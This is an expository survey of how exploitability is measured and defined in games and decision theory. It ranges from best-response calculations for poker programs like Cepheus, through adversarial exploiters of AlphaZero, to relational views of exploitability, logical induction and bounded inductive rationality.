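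In a game with several rounds, the calculation starts at the ends of the game and works back. Where the best responder acts, the calculation keeps the action with the highest total. Where the opponent or the dealer acts, it adds up the totals from the different branches. When it reaches the start, it has produced both the best response and the amount that response earns.

Most games treat the two seats differently, so a program needs a strategy for each. NashConv is the sum of the program's losses to a best responder in the two seats, each measured from the value of the game in that seat. In a zero-sum game the two values cancel, which leaves a simpler formula:

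NashConv = what a best responder wins from the program's first-seat strategy + what a best responder wins from its second-seat strategy

Suppose the bluffer above also plays the queen's seat perfectly. A best responder loses 25 cents in one seat and wins 75 cents in the other, for a NashConv of 50 cents. If the players alternate seats, the bluffer's exploitability per hand is half of that, or 25 cents. The formula doesn't require the value of the game, which nobody knows for most large games.

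### Exact figures for limit hold'em

Two-player limit hold'em, a form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, has about 10^18 states. A computer that examined three billion states a second would need ten years to visit them all. Johanson and colleagues cut the best-response calculation to about a day on 72 processors. Because neither player can see the other's cards, the probabilities of the opponent's possible hands are the same whichever hand the best responder holds. The largest speedup came from calculating these probabilities once and reusing them for up to 1,326 hands.

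They measured losses in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A rule of thumb among professionals is that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 of these units per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750.

Seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition had exploitabilities between 135 and 422, which were hard to infer from their match results. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, beat the least exploitable one by about 3, even though Rockhopper's exploitability was 300, more than twice as high. PULPO, which won the event that rewarded total winnings against the whole field, had an exploitability of 399. Its designers had chosen to accept greater worst-case losses to win more from weak opponents.

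*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program that all but solved the game. Cepheus, first announced in 2015, played against itself for 68 days on 4,800 processor cores. At every decision it kept a running total of how much better each action would have done, and it shifted towards the actions with positive totals. This reduced its exploitability to 0.986.

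Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" at that level because a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish Cepheus from a perfect player. Someone who played the best response to it without a mistake for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day, would play about 61 million hands and still have about one chance in twenty of finishing behind. The calculation also bounds the value of the dealer's seat. As dealer, Cepheus guarantees itself at least 87.7, and in the other seat it holds any dealer to at most 89.7. The gap between the two figures is its NashConv.

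Bowling and colleagues had a nearly perfect player, so they could compare how much earlier programs lost to it with how much each program would have lost to a best response tailored to that program.

| Program | Loss to its best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
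| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than its predecessors did but was far more exploitable. Its designers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed finer detail but gave no guarantee about the combined strategy. Cepheus won only 19 a hand from Hyperborean 2009, while a best response would have won 441. Among people who played Cepheus often on its website, the best fifth lost 87 a hand, far more than any program in the table. Nobody can calculate how exploitable those people were, because that would require a complete strategy for each of them.

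The builders of most of these programs could not solve the full game, so they grouped similar hands together, solved the resulting smaller game for an equilibrium, and used that solution in the full game. Johanson and colleagues found that as the algorithm approached a perfect solution of the smaller game, exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly. In another test, programs trained with a 7% bonus for the winner were slightly less exploitable in ordinary poker than one trained without the bonus. A program can therefore be almost unexploitable in the smaller game but highly exploitable in the full one.

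The worst-case loss for the best of the 2010 programs is exactly 135 a hand, but Johanson and colleagues add that an opponent who did not know the program's whole strategy in advance would be unlikely to win that much. The program was never likely to meet an opponent with that knowledge.

### Lower bounds for larger games

No-limit hold'em lets players choose how much to bet and has around 10^160 decision points, too many for any computer to visit. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), by Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling, introduced a shortcut called local best response, in which an exploiter plays against a poker program. The exploiter uses the program's strategy and its bets so far to work out how likely each hidden hand is. It then looks a short way ahead and scores its options as though the program would call from then on. The exploiter's winnings are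 a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

By that bound, all the programs tested, including the second and third best in the 2016 competition, were exploitable for substantially more than a player who folds every hand. Programs that grouped similar hands together lost more than three big blinds a hand, over four times what a player loses by always folding. A program could avoid grouping hands only by considering very few bet sizes, which exploiters could also take advantage of.

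Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with learning so that the method would work in almost any two-player zero-sum game. Once the program's strategy is fixed, its moves can be treated as part of the environment, like rolls of a die, so finding a best response becomes an ordinary single-player learning problem.

Their method, approximate best response, adapts the training procedure of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself. Before each move, the exploiter draws a possible set of hidden cards, using the probabilities implied by the target program's strategy and the play so far. It then simulates play until the game ends or reaches a position that its neural network can score. It repeats this many times (800 in the card games) and chooses its move according to how often it tried each option.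 The network then learns to predict the search's choices and the results of games, which improves later searches.

In games where the exact exploitability was available, Timbers and colleagues could check how much of it their exploiter found. Leduc is a toy form of poker with six cards and two betting rounds. Liar's Dice is a bluffing game with hidden dice. The hold'em test allowed only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot, or bet everything.

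| Game | Strategy tested | Exact NashConv | Found by approximate best response | Found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 (86%) | |
| Leduc | Learned | 4.78 | 4.46 (93%) | |
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.56 | 1.47 (94%) | |
| Liar's Dice | Learned | 1.58 | 1.53 (97%) | |
| No-limit hold'em | Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 (69%) | 2.31 (99%) |
| No-limit hold'em | Random | 8.80 | 8.71 (99%) | 5.69 (65%) |

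Local best response does very well against a player who always calls, because it assumes its opponent will do that. It does much worse against random play, where winning the most requires planning several steps ahead. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, later built an exploiter that won significantly more from SlumBot, a strong no-limit poker program, than approximate best response did. A lower bound on exploitability therefore depends partly on the method used to find it.

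A match can greatly understate exploitability, as it did for the learned Leduc strategy. The strategy lost 0.72 chips a game to a player very close to equilibrium. Its NashConv was 4.78, which is the sum over both seats, so a best response would have won an average of 2.39 chips a game. The equilibrium player won only 30% of that. The learned strategy was slightly more exploitable than random play. The match gave a much better estimate in Liar's Dice, where the equilibrium player won 0.655 of a possible 0.79.

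*AlphaExploitem* (2026) studies poker programs that learn to exploit mistakes. It scores them by this same fraction, their winnings divided by a best response's. The fraction means little against a nearly perfect opponent. Against one of the study's opponents, a best response wins only about 0.001 big blinds a hand, and differences that small can't be distinguished from noise.

### AlphaZero and the program that always resigns

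Timbers and colleagues also trained their own versions of AlphaZero and tested the exploiter against them. In chess, it learned to beat a version trained for 50,000 steps but not those trained for 100,000 or more. The later versions could presumably still be beaten, since they were not especially strong and lost to the higher levels of Stockfish, a standard chess program. But the exploiter started from random play and never won a game against them, so it had no success to learn from.

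In Go, the exploiter learned to beat AlphaZero, however long AlphaZero searched before each move, by exploiting the way computer programs score a finished game. It steered towards positions that AlphaZero rated, with high confidence, as already won, and AlphaZero then passed and ended the game. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win, but the computer scoring left them on the board. AlphaZero lost under the rules in use, although many Go players would not say it was outplayed. The attack on KataGo used the same kind of training against a fixed opponent.

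Timbers and colleagues object that exact exploitability can't distinguish a strong chess program with one losing line from a program that always resigns. This objection applies mainly to games like chess and Go, which have no dice or hidden cards. It applies less to poker, where chance and deliberate randomising spread the losses out and programs get different exploitability figures, such as 135 and 422.

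Their remedy is to measure how much training an exploiter needs, and this does distinguish such programs. Any exploiter wins its first game against the program that always resigns. When AlphaZero searched longer in Go, the exploiter still won in the end but needed significantly more training.

But the length of training also depends on the exploiter. Timbers and colleagues suggest giving the chess exploiter a head start by first training its network on games that AlphaZero played against itself. If that worked, the same AlphaZero would count as easier to exploit. Measuring exploitability by training length therefore doesn't provide the single figure that attracted the solver builders.

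Researchers have since applied trained exploiters to many kinds of agent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds fixed the strategies produced by several standard training methods and trains an exploiter against each in a two-player game. Every fixed strategy lost more than half its games. Agents that had learned independently lost 91% to 96% of their games, depending on the side they played, and agents trained against a league of opponents lost 94%.

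Solly, a program for a cut-down version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, held up much better. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) tested it in the two-player game against people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s. Solly won 48% of 100 hands, too small a sample to show whether it was better or worse than its opponents. Against an opponent trained to exploit it, Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands and lost an average of $12 per 100 hands at stakes of $1 a hand. An exploiter with a network four times as large did no better, which is some evidence that Solly could not be exploited much further, though Dewey and colleagues rightly call their figure a lower bound on its exploitability.

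### Exploiting others without becoming exploitable

A player can try to win more than an equilibrium strategy would by modeling the opponent and playing a best response to the model. This can be risky even when the model is nearly right. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 34% of the time and the other two moves 33% each. The best response is to play paper every time, which gains an average of a hundredth of a point a round but loses a full point a round if the opponent switches to always playing scissors.

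Ganzfried and Sun list several ways a model of an opponent can be wrong. The opponent may be improving, or may have played badly on purpose to invite a counter-attack. The observations may be noisy, or the modeller may have started from false assumptions. Ganzfried and Sun also prove that if the opponent's probabilities differ only slightly from the model's, the best response to the model earns only slightly less than expected, so the danger comes from opponents whose play differs greatly from the model.

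A restricted Nash response is a compromise in which the player assumes that the opponent will follow the model with probability p and will otherwise be free to play as well as possible. The player doesn't know which of these opponents it faces and looks for an equilibrium of the combined game. If p is zero, the result is ordinary equilibrium play, and if p is one, it is a best response to the model.

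The rock-heavy player from the earlier example plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. With p set to 0.75, the restricted response to this player is to play paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third, and never scissors. The table compares this response with a simpler compromise that plays the best response in a randomly chosen third of the rounds and the equilibrium in the rest.

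| Strategy | Rock, paper, scissors | Gain from the rock-heavy player | Worst-case exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random mixture | 2/9, 5/9, 2/9 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Restricted response | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Best response | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The restricted response earns twice as much as the mixture for the same risk. It plays paper more often only by playing scissors less, since scissors is the worst move against an opponent who favors rock. It still plays enough rock to limit its losses if the opponent switches to scissors. Milec and colleagues note that no other strategy can win more against the opponent model than a restricted response with the same exploitability.

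Ganzfried and Sun think this method is too cautious because, even with p at a typical 0.95 or 0.99, it guards against an opponent who knows the player's strategy and replies perfectly. When the player is fairly confident in the opponent model, they prefer guarding against strategies close to that model.

Li and Huang took the opposite approach in July 2026 and made protection against the worst case a hard limit. Their program starts from equilibrium play and counts how often its opponent bets, calls and folds in different situations. It treats a habit as real only when the evidence clearly separates it from equilibrium play, and then computes restricted responses at several values of p. Before using any of these strategies, it calculates an exact best response to it, and discards the strategy if that best response could win more than a set budget.

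They tested the program in Leduc against 24 flawed opponents, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. Half the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and the other half deviated a little everywhere.

| Method | Average gain, chips per hand | Highest exploitability of any strategy used |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for proof of profit, then play a full best response to the model | 0.034 | Not certified |
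| Random mixture of equilibrium and best response | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Exact best response to each opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The random mixture earned slightly more, but one of its strategies was exploitable for nearly fourteen times the budget. Li and Huang then tried opponents designed to exploit their program. One recomputed its best response whenever the program changed strategy. It never won more than 0.063 chips a hand on average with the budget, but won 1.79 without it. Another opponent pretended to have a weakness and then attacked. It won 0.009 a hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

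A wrong model of the opponent can reduce the program's winnings, but it can't push the program's expected loss above the limit, because the program checks the strategy it will actually play. This is a strong practical argument for using worst-case exploitability, since a weaker player who fears deception can decide in advance how much to risk.

With this protection, the program won less than a fifth of what exact best responses would have won, mainly because small habits take a long time to confirm. Confirming that a frequency has changed from 10% to 28% takes around a thousand observations, and 800 hands supply only tens for each type of situation. Of the 12 opponents with small deviations everywhere, the program acted against one after 800 hands and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, it won nothing from three opponents, although at least 1.3 chips a hand were available from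 each, because the situation where they blundered came up too rarely.

The check also requires computing an exact best response. That computation takes about three milliseconds in Leduc hold'em but is infeasible in Go or full no-limit hold'em, where a designer can only train exploiters and hope they find the worst weaknesses.

### More players and other payoffs

The proof that equilibrium play is safe assumes a game with only two players, in which whatever one loses, the other wins. With three players, one player's mistake can cost a second player money and benefit the third.

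Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a dollar. If everybody tosses a fair coin, everyone averages zero, and this is an equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Everybody showing heads is also an equilibrium. But if two players always show heads and the third tosses her coin, she is the odd one out half the time and loses a dollar a round on average, even though each player is using a strategy from some equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, combining strategies from different equilibria can't hurt either player this way, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

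Something similar seems to happen in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and need one another's help to win. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program entirely by self-play for a version of the game in which players can't talk. It became superhuman in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, six copies of it easily beat a single program that had learned from human games, but one copy did poorly against six human-trained programs. Bakhtin and colleagues take this as evidence that the game has several incompatible equilibria, and that a program can find one of them by self-play without learning to play well with people.

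Researchers still calculate exploitability for such games, but the number means less. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, pitted one exploiter against six copies of each program they had trained. The strongest exploiters won 48% of the time, compared with the roughly 14% expected if all seven players were equal. That figure changed little as the programs trained, but a more limited exploiter, which chose its moves by imitating humans and sampled only a few of its opponents' possible moves, did worse and worse. Whether the programs were becoming less exploitable therefore depended on the choice of exploiter.

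Dewey and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Solly in three-player Liar's Poker, with one exploiter against two copies of Solly. The exploiter won about one unit a round from an early version and about a quarter of a unit from later ones. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn two units a round. Even a score of zero would show only that one outsider can't profit against two copies of Solly, not how one copy would fare against two other players.

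The guarantee fails even with two players if their payoffs don't sum to zero. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and it is an equilibrium for one to go straight and the other to swerve. A driver who goes straight, as this equilibrium prescribes, will crash if the other driver also goes straight. The crash hurts her too, but that doesn't protect him. The usual calculation also changes meaning, because a best responder's gain no longer measures the other player's loss, as in the repeated donation game. Players who meet repeatedly and could profit from cooperating need a different kind of guarantee.

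## Exploitability as relative to an opponent or a class of opponents

Worst-case exploitability assumes an all-knowing opponent, which few agents will ever meet. The relational view replaces that opponent with a particular one, or a class of opponents with limited knowledge and abilities. An agent is then exploitable only if some opponent in the class can find one of its mistakes and profit from it.

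### Errors that a given observer can predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, developed a version of this view for reasoning about agents more capable than the people studying them. His idea of relative efficiency, as described on Arbital, has two parts. An agent's beliefs are efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. Its choices are efficient relative to you if you can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it picked.

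An efficient agent can still make mistakes. Suppose a very capable AI system estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. It will not get the number exactly right, but you can't predict the direction of its error. If you had a good reason to expect an answer 10% too high, the system could find the same reason and lower its answer.

The prices of heavily traded shares behave in much the same way over short periods. Suppose an investor thinks a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying where it is. She thinks the price may well move sharply, but her expected change is 0.3 × $10 − 0.2 × $15 = $0, so she can't expect to profit by buying or selling. An executive who has seen the company's unpublished accounts may know that the price is about to fall, and could then exploit a price that is efficient relative to the investor.

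A modern chess program's choice of moves could be efficient relative to an ordinary player but not relative to a grandmaster. If the program makes a move that looks like a blunder to the ordinary player, she should conclude that she has missed something, because she can't improve on its play by studying the board herself. A grandmaster with hours to think might occasionally find a real mistake.

Arbital denies that companies are efficient in this sense. A company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whom many investors had considered a bad choice for years. Those investors had predicted the error correctly but had no way to make money by correcting it. Exploitation of this kind therefore requires both a predictable error and a way to profit from correcting it.

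One reader of the Arbital page objected that efficiency means being smarter than the observer in every way, while most arguments about powerful AI concern systems that are smarter in only some ways. KataGo's defeat by a much weaker program supports the objection, because it shows that an agent can be a better player than its opponent without being efficient relative to that opponent.

### Why strong reasoners may look consistent

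In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky extends this reasoning to the consistency of beliefs and preferences. Inconsistent agents sometimes waste money, as in money pumps. Programmers will notice such waste and fix it, training will penalise it, and a capable agent may notice it in itself. These corrections don't require knowing any theorem about rationality, since a visible loss is reason enough to change the behaviour.

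An inconsistency that a human can predict takes little computing power to find. A process strong enough to produce a superhuman agent should therefore have removed it already, provided it does enough damage to be worth removing. The remaining inconsistencies should be ones that humans can't predict, so the agent will look consistent to them.

Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that the agent will be consistent, because perfect consistency takes more computing power than any real agent has. Suppose A is a theorem that the agent hasn't proved, and B is a lemma that would make A easy to prove. The agent might give A a probability of 40% when asked about A alone. When it is later asked about "A and B", it sees how B would help and answers 60%. By the laws of probability, "A and B" can't be more likely than A. But the agent never holds both opinions at once, and it changed its answer because it thought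 of something new, not because it learned anything new about the outside world.

A bookmaker who knew about the lemma could still profit. He could buy a $1 ticket on A from the agent for 40 cents, mention the lemma, and then sell the agent a $1 ticket on "A and B" for 60 cents. Whenever he has to pay out on the second ticket, he collects on the first, so he gains at least 20 cents. To plan this, he has to know that B is the key to A before the agent does. An observer weaker than the agent will seldom know this first, but a stronger one often will. An agent that looks consistent to weaker observers can therefore still be exploited by stronger ones.

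Arbital also describes possible exceptions. Some inconsistencies may be predictable but harmless, in which case neither the agent nor its makers have a reason to use computing power to remove them. A system that gets its abilities from running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware might also become very capable without going through the process that removes inconsistencies.

### When consistency is not worth its price

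The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that capable agents will remove all their exploitable preferences. He criticises an argument that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility, which means always choosing the option with the highest average value by their own probabilities and preferences. According to that argument, anyone could exploit a system that chose differently, and capable systems will not let this happen.

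Bales replies that there is no benefit in being immune to exploitation that will never occur. Suppose an AI system has circular preferences about some rare mineral. To profit from these preferences, a trader has to know about them, want to take advantage of them and have some of the mineral to trade. If no such trader exists, the circular preferences do not harm the system.

People may be unable to exploit a Dutch book even when everyone can see it. At one point during the 2016 US presidential election, the prediction market PredictIt gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning, while the larger market BetFair gave her 80%. Buying a $1 ticket on Clinton for 60 cents at PredictIt and one on Donald Trump for 20 cents at BetFair would have cost 80 cents and almost certainly returned a dollar. But the gap persisted because so few people could profit from it. PredictIt accepted only US citizens,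 who could not legally bet at BetFair, and it charged fees on profits and withdrawals and capped each bet at $850.

Immunity to money pumps also gives an agent only limited protection, because an opponent may exploit the agent in other ways. Fraudsters lie to their victims, better-informed investors profit from worse-informed ones, and armed states threaten weaker ones. These methods work even on victims whose preferences are perfectly consistent.

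Consistency also has drawbacks. Choosing exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would, in a detailed model of the world, requires more computation than any real system can manage. A rougher model makes the calculation feasible but leaves out detail that may matter. Removing inconsistencies also leaves a system less effort for, say, understanding financial markets, which might protect it from more actual losses.

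Bales offers company boards as evidence that successful decision-makers can have circular preferences. Suppose a board of three decides by majority vote. Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to choose Z over X. The board's preferences are circular even though each member's preferences are consistent. Someone who controlled the order of the votes could take advantage of this, but competition has not driven companies to give up majority voting.

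The obvious reply is that developers will work very hard to make AI systems capable, probably with help from AI systems, and will discard those that perform badly. This should remove errors that seriously disadvantage a system. *Agency and Coherence*, a short online essay, adds that the pressure to remove errors grows once some agents are consistent. In a world without traders, an inconsistent agent loses resources only when it stumbles into a bad sequence of choices, but consistent agents will create such sequences on purpose.

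A comment on that essay shows why the pressure may still leave some errors in place. Suppose one agent never errs and takes one second per step, while a rival takes 0.99 seconds but makes a ruinous error on one step in a hundred. The rival's chance of completing 68 steps without an error is 0.99^68, or about 50.5%, so it wins more often than not in races of up to 68 steps. This calculation would no longer apply if opponents could deliberately provoke the rival's errors.

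Bales accepts a weaker version of the reply. He expects optimisation to make AI systems more consistent, but not fully consistent, and to have the strongest effect in situations that arise often or where exploitation is a serious risk. This seems right, but it means that past performance offers only limited reassurance. Training removes weaknesses that have already caused harm, whether through an opponent or by accident. There is no comparable reason to expect it to remove a weakness that nobody has yet found, and a new opponent may be the first to find it.

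### When exploiters compete with each other

Whether a trader can exploit an agent may also depend on how many other traders there are. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that competition can protect consumers whom a monopolist could exploit.

Suppose a consumer lives for three periods and always cares half as much about each later period as about the present one. In the first period she values the second and third equally, but when the second arrives, she cares twice as much about it as about the third. She doesn't foresee this change. Her satisfaction from consuming c units in a period is the natural logarithm of c, and she starts with three units for the first period, two for the second and one for the third.

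| | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she starts with | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Monopolist, after the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Monopolist, after the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| Competing traders, after the first trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Competing traders, after the second trade | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The monopolist begins by evening out the consumer's consumption over her last two periods, which she wants, and charges almost as much as the change is worth to her. In the second period she wants to shift consumption forward again, and he charges for that too. She ends up with less in every period, and he keeps about a third of a unit. If traders compete instead, they undercut each other until they exchange units one for one, so she makes the same two changes and ends up where she began.

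Laibson and Yariv show that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. They allow her to have any beliefs about her future behaviour, including wrong ones, but assume that her preferences are time-separable, meaning that her total satisfaction at any moment is a sum of separate amounts for the different periods. Such a sum ranks options without a cycle, so the theorem covers people who change their minds over time but not the coffee drinker whose preferences run in a circle at a single moment. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives a different condition on changing tastes that also prevents a consumer from trading herself into poverty, without requiring time-separability.

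Trading also has to be free. In *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that transaction costs make Dutch books plausible again, but only against people with mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour, such as the consumer in the table.

The theorem supports the relational view, because the consumer's preferences and mistakes are the same in both halves of the table. It also means that the absence of Dutch books in a market is poor evidence that its traders are consistent. But competition gives the consumer only limited protection. In the first period she would have preferred to end up with 1.5 units in each later period, and she doesn't get that.

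Competition among traders may not help her either, because it lowers the price only if several of them can see the same opportunity. A trader much more capable than the rest may be the only one to notice her weakness, and can then charge her as a monopolist would.

### Choosing a class of opponents

The main objection to the relational view is practical. The designer of a trading program or a poker bot rarely knows in advance whom it will face, and the opponents may change once it is in use. Even if the designer knows whether one opponent can exploit it, they know little about whether the next one can.

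A designer can fix a class of opponents and look for a guarantee against all of them. If the class is too narrow, it may leave out the opponent who matters. Defining the class by a limit on computing power is attractive because it covers strategies that nobody has thought of yet. If she can prove that no strategy a computer can run within a certain time will exploit her program, she doesn't have to imagine those strategies.

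### A market that resists every polynomial-time trader

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) prove a guarantee of this kind for beliefs about mathematics. The laws of probability require anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be equally certain of every other theorem, including those with proofs too long for anyone to find. No one can achieve this ordinary consistency, so Garrabrant and colleagues keep the Dutch-book test but limit the bookmakers' computing power.

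In this model, a reasoner assigns a probability to each mathematical statement and revises the probabilities every day, while a slow, mechanical process keeps adding to a list of proved theorems. The probabilities serve as market prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner must be willing to buy or sell any number of shares at the current price.

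A trader is a rule that decides each day how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. The rule must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price changes the order only slightly.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the most she could have lost is what she spent before then, which is less than $50. From then on she gains 50 cents a day forever. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market when her possible losses are limited but her possible gains are unlimited. They calculate both by valuing her shares in every way consistent with what has been proved so far.

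A trader can exploit the market without knowing which statements are true. Suppose she pays $2 for ten shares in one statement and $3 for ten shares in another, and the process later proves that at least one of the two is true. Her shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which one is true. If the market keeps offering those prices, she can repeat the trade and gain without limit.

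A market that no polynomial-time trader exploits is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues build one from three parts.

The market maker examines a single trader's rule for the day, then sets prices against her. If she would buy a share below 70 cents and sell it above, the market maker sets the price at 70 cents and she does neither. If she would buy at any price, it sets the price at $1, where she can't make a profit. With many statements, each price may affect her orders for all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable prices still exist, and the market maker finds good approximations by trying one set of prices after another. On day n it lets her gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, so her total gain never exceeds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1.

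The budgeter gives a trader a fixed sum to lose and shrinks her orders whenever they might cost more than she has left.

The trading firm combines all the polynomial-time traders into one. It numbers them and adds one more each day. It runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, and so on, because there is no way to tell in advance how much a trader might lose before it starts to win. The firm divides the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(k+b), so trader 7 with a budget of $3 trades at 1/1,024 of its normal size. The combined losses of all the losing copies therefore never exceed $2.

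To prove that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market, suppose one could. The firm contains a copy of that trader with a large enough budget, and a fixed fraction of the copy's unlimited gain is still unlimited. The other copies can lose at most $2 in total, so the firm's gain would also be unlimited. But the market maker sets prices that keep the firm's gain below $1, so no such trader exists.

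Traders' orders must change continuously with prices because prices and orders depend on each other. Suppose a statement is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, and a trader buys it below 50 cents and otherwise sells it. The market maker could find no price at which this trader stopped trading. A trader whose orders change continuously must pass from buying to selling through a price at which she does neither. The class therefore excludes traders who switch between buying and selling over an arbitrarily small difference in price, as well as those who need too much time.

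### Who has to be stronger

The market is protected because it does more computing than any trader in the class. Each day it runs every trader admitted so far and then searches for prices that defeat all of them together. It also moves last, with full access to their rules. In accounts of exploitation, the stronger party usually uses the weaker one's strategy to plan against it, but here the market uses the traders' strategies to avoid being exploited.

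The guarantee therefore doesn't protect a weaker agent from a stronger one. Suppose the market quotes a price each day for the statement that some very remote digit of pi is a 7. If neither the market nor its traders can predict these digits, the price settles near 10 cents. Then a trader joins who has enough computing power to work out the digits. She buys when the digit is a 7, gaining 90 cents, and sells otherwise, gaining 10 cents. She averages 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 cents a share, even though traders in the market's own class still can't exploit it. She can keep her risk small by waiting for old bets to settle before making many new ones.

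Enlarging the class would protect the market from her, but the market would need even more computing power. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, notes that the definition does not depend on polynomial time. A designer could choose a smaller class, such as traders whose running time grows in proportion to n, and get a faster market with cruder beliefs.

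The result proves that resistance to a whole class of traders is possible, but it doesn't give a designer a usable defence. Even within the class, the guarantee rules out only unlimited losses. The proof implies that a copy of trader k with budget b can win at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars from this market. That is about $3,000 for trader 7 with a budget of $3, but more than $3 quadrillion for trader 40 with a budget of $10. There is also no computable way to predict how long the market will take to become confident of a given theorem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research problems, adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

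### Agents that can refuse a bet

The market has to accept every bet at its own prices, whereas most agents can decline bets. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar approach to an agent that makes choices. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, states how much reward it expects, and then sees the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given.

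In each round, each hypothesis the agent considers gives a recommended option and a promised reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent rational if it meets two conditions. First, its own estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis's promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's estimates, the agent may keep ignoring that hypothesis only if it has tested the recommendations and found that the actual rewards fall further and further short of those promised.

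An auction can produce such an agent. The hypotheses bid for the right to make each decision, and none can bid more than it has. The winner pays the amount it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so a bankrupt hypothesis can eventually bid again.

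Suppose an agent chooses between a stated amount and a payment equal to a digit far along in pi's binary expansion. If the agent can't predict such digits, it learns to value the digit at one half. It takes the stated amount when that is more than one half and chooses the digit when it is less.

Like the market, the agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it guards against. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an equal amount is not enough under mild conditions, though the extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes.

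But one of their results holds however powerful the opponent is. If the agent can easily identify an option that always pays at least a certain amount, in the long run it earns at least that amount on average. Suppose an opponent who can predict the agent perfectly offers it a choice between 50 cents and a sealed box, and puts a dollar in the box only when he predicts that the agent will take the 50 cents. The box is empty whenever the agent chooses it, so the agent learns to take the 50 cents almost every time. Similarly, an agent that can always refuse to bet will lose nothing on average in the long run, even to a bookmaker who knows far more than it does.

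This guarantee is only as good as the best option that is safe by itself. Rock-paper-scissors has no such option, because each move loses to another. The agent can be sure only of the worst possible result, a loss of one point a round, whereas choosing each move equally often at random guarantees an average of zero. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' theorem about games, two agents that both meet their standard can even settle into a pattern where one loses about 99 rounds in every 100. Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in games where each would gain by not cooperating.

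A stricter standard could rule out the lopsided pattern by requiring the agent to randomise, as many rules for learning in games do. Oesterheld and colleagues decline to add this requirement because they find it implausible that rationality requires anyone to act at random.

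## How much advantage more memory, lookahead and computing power give

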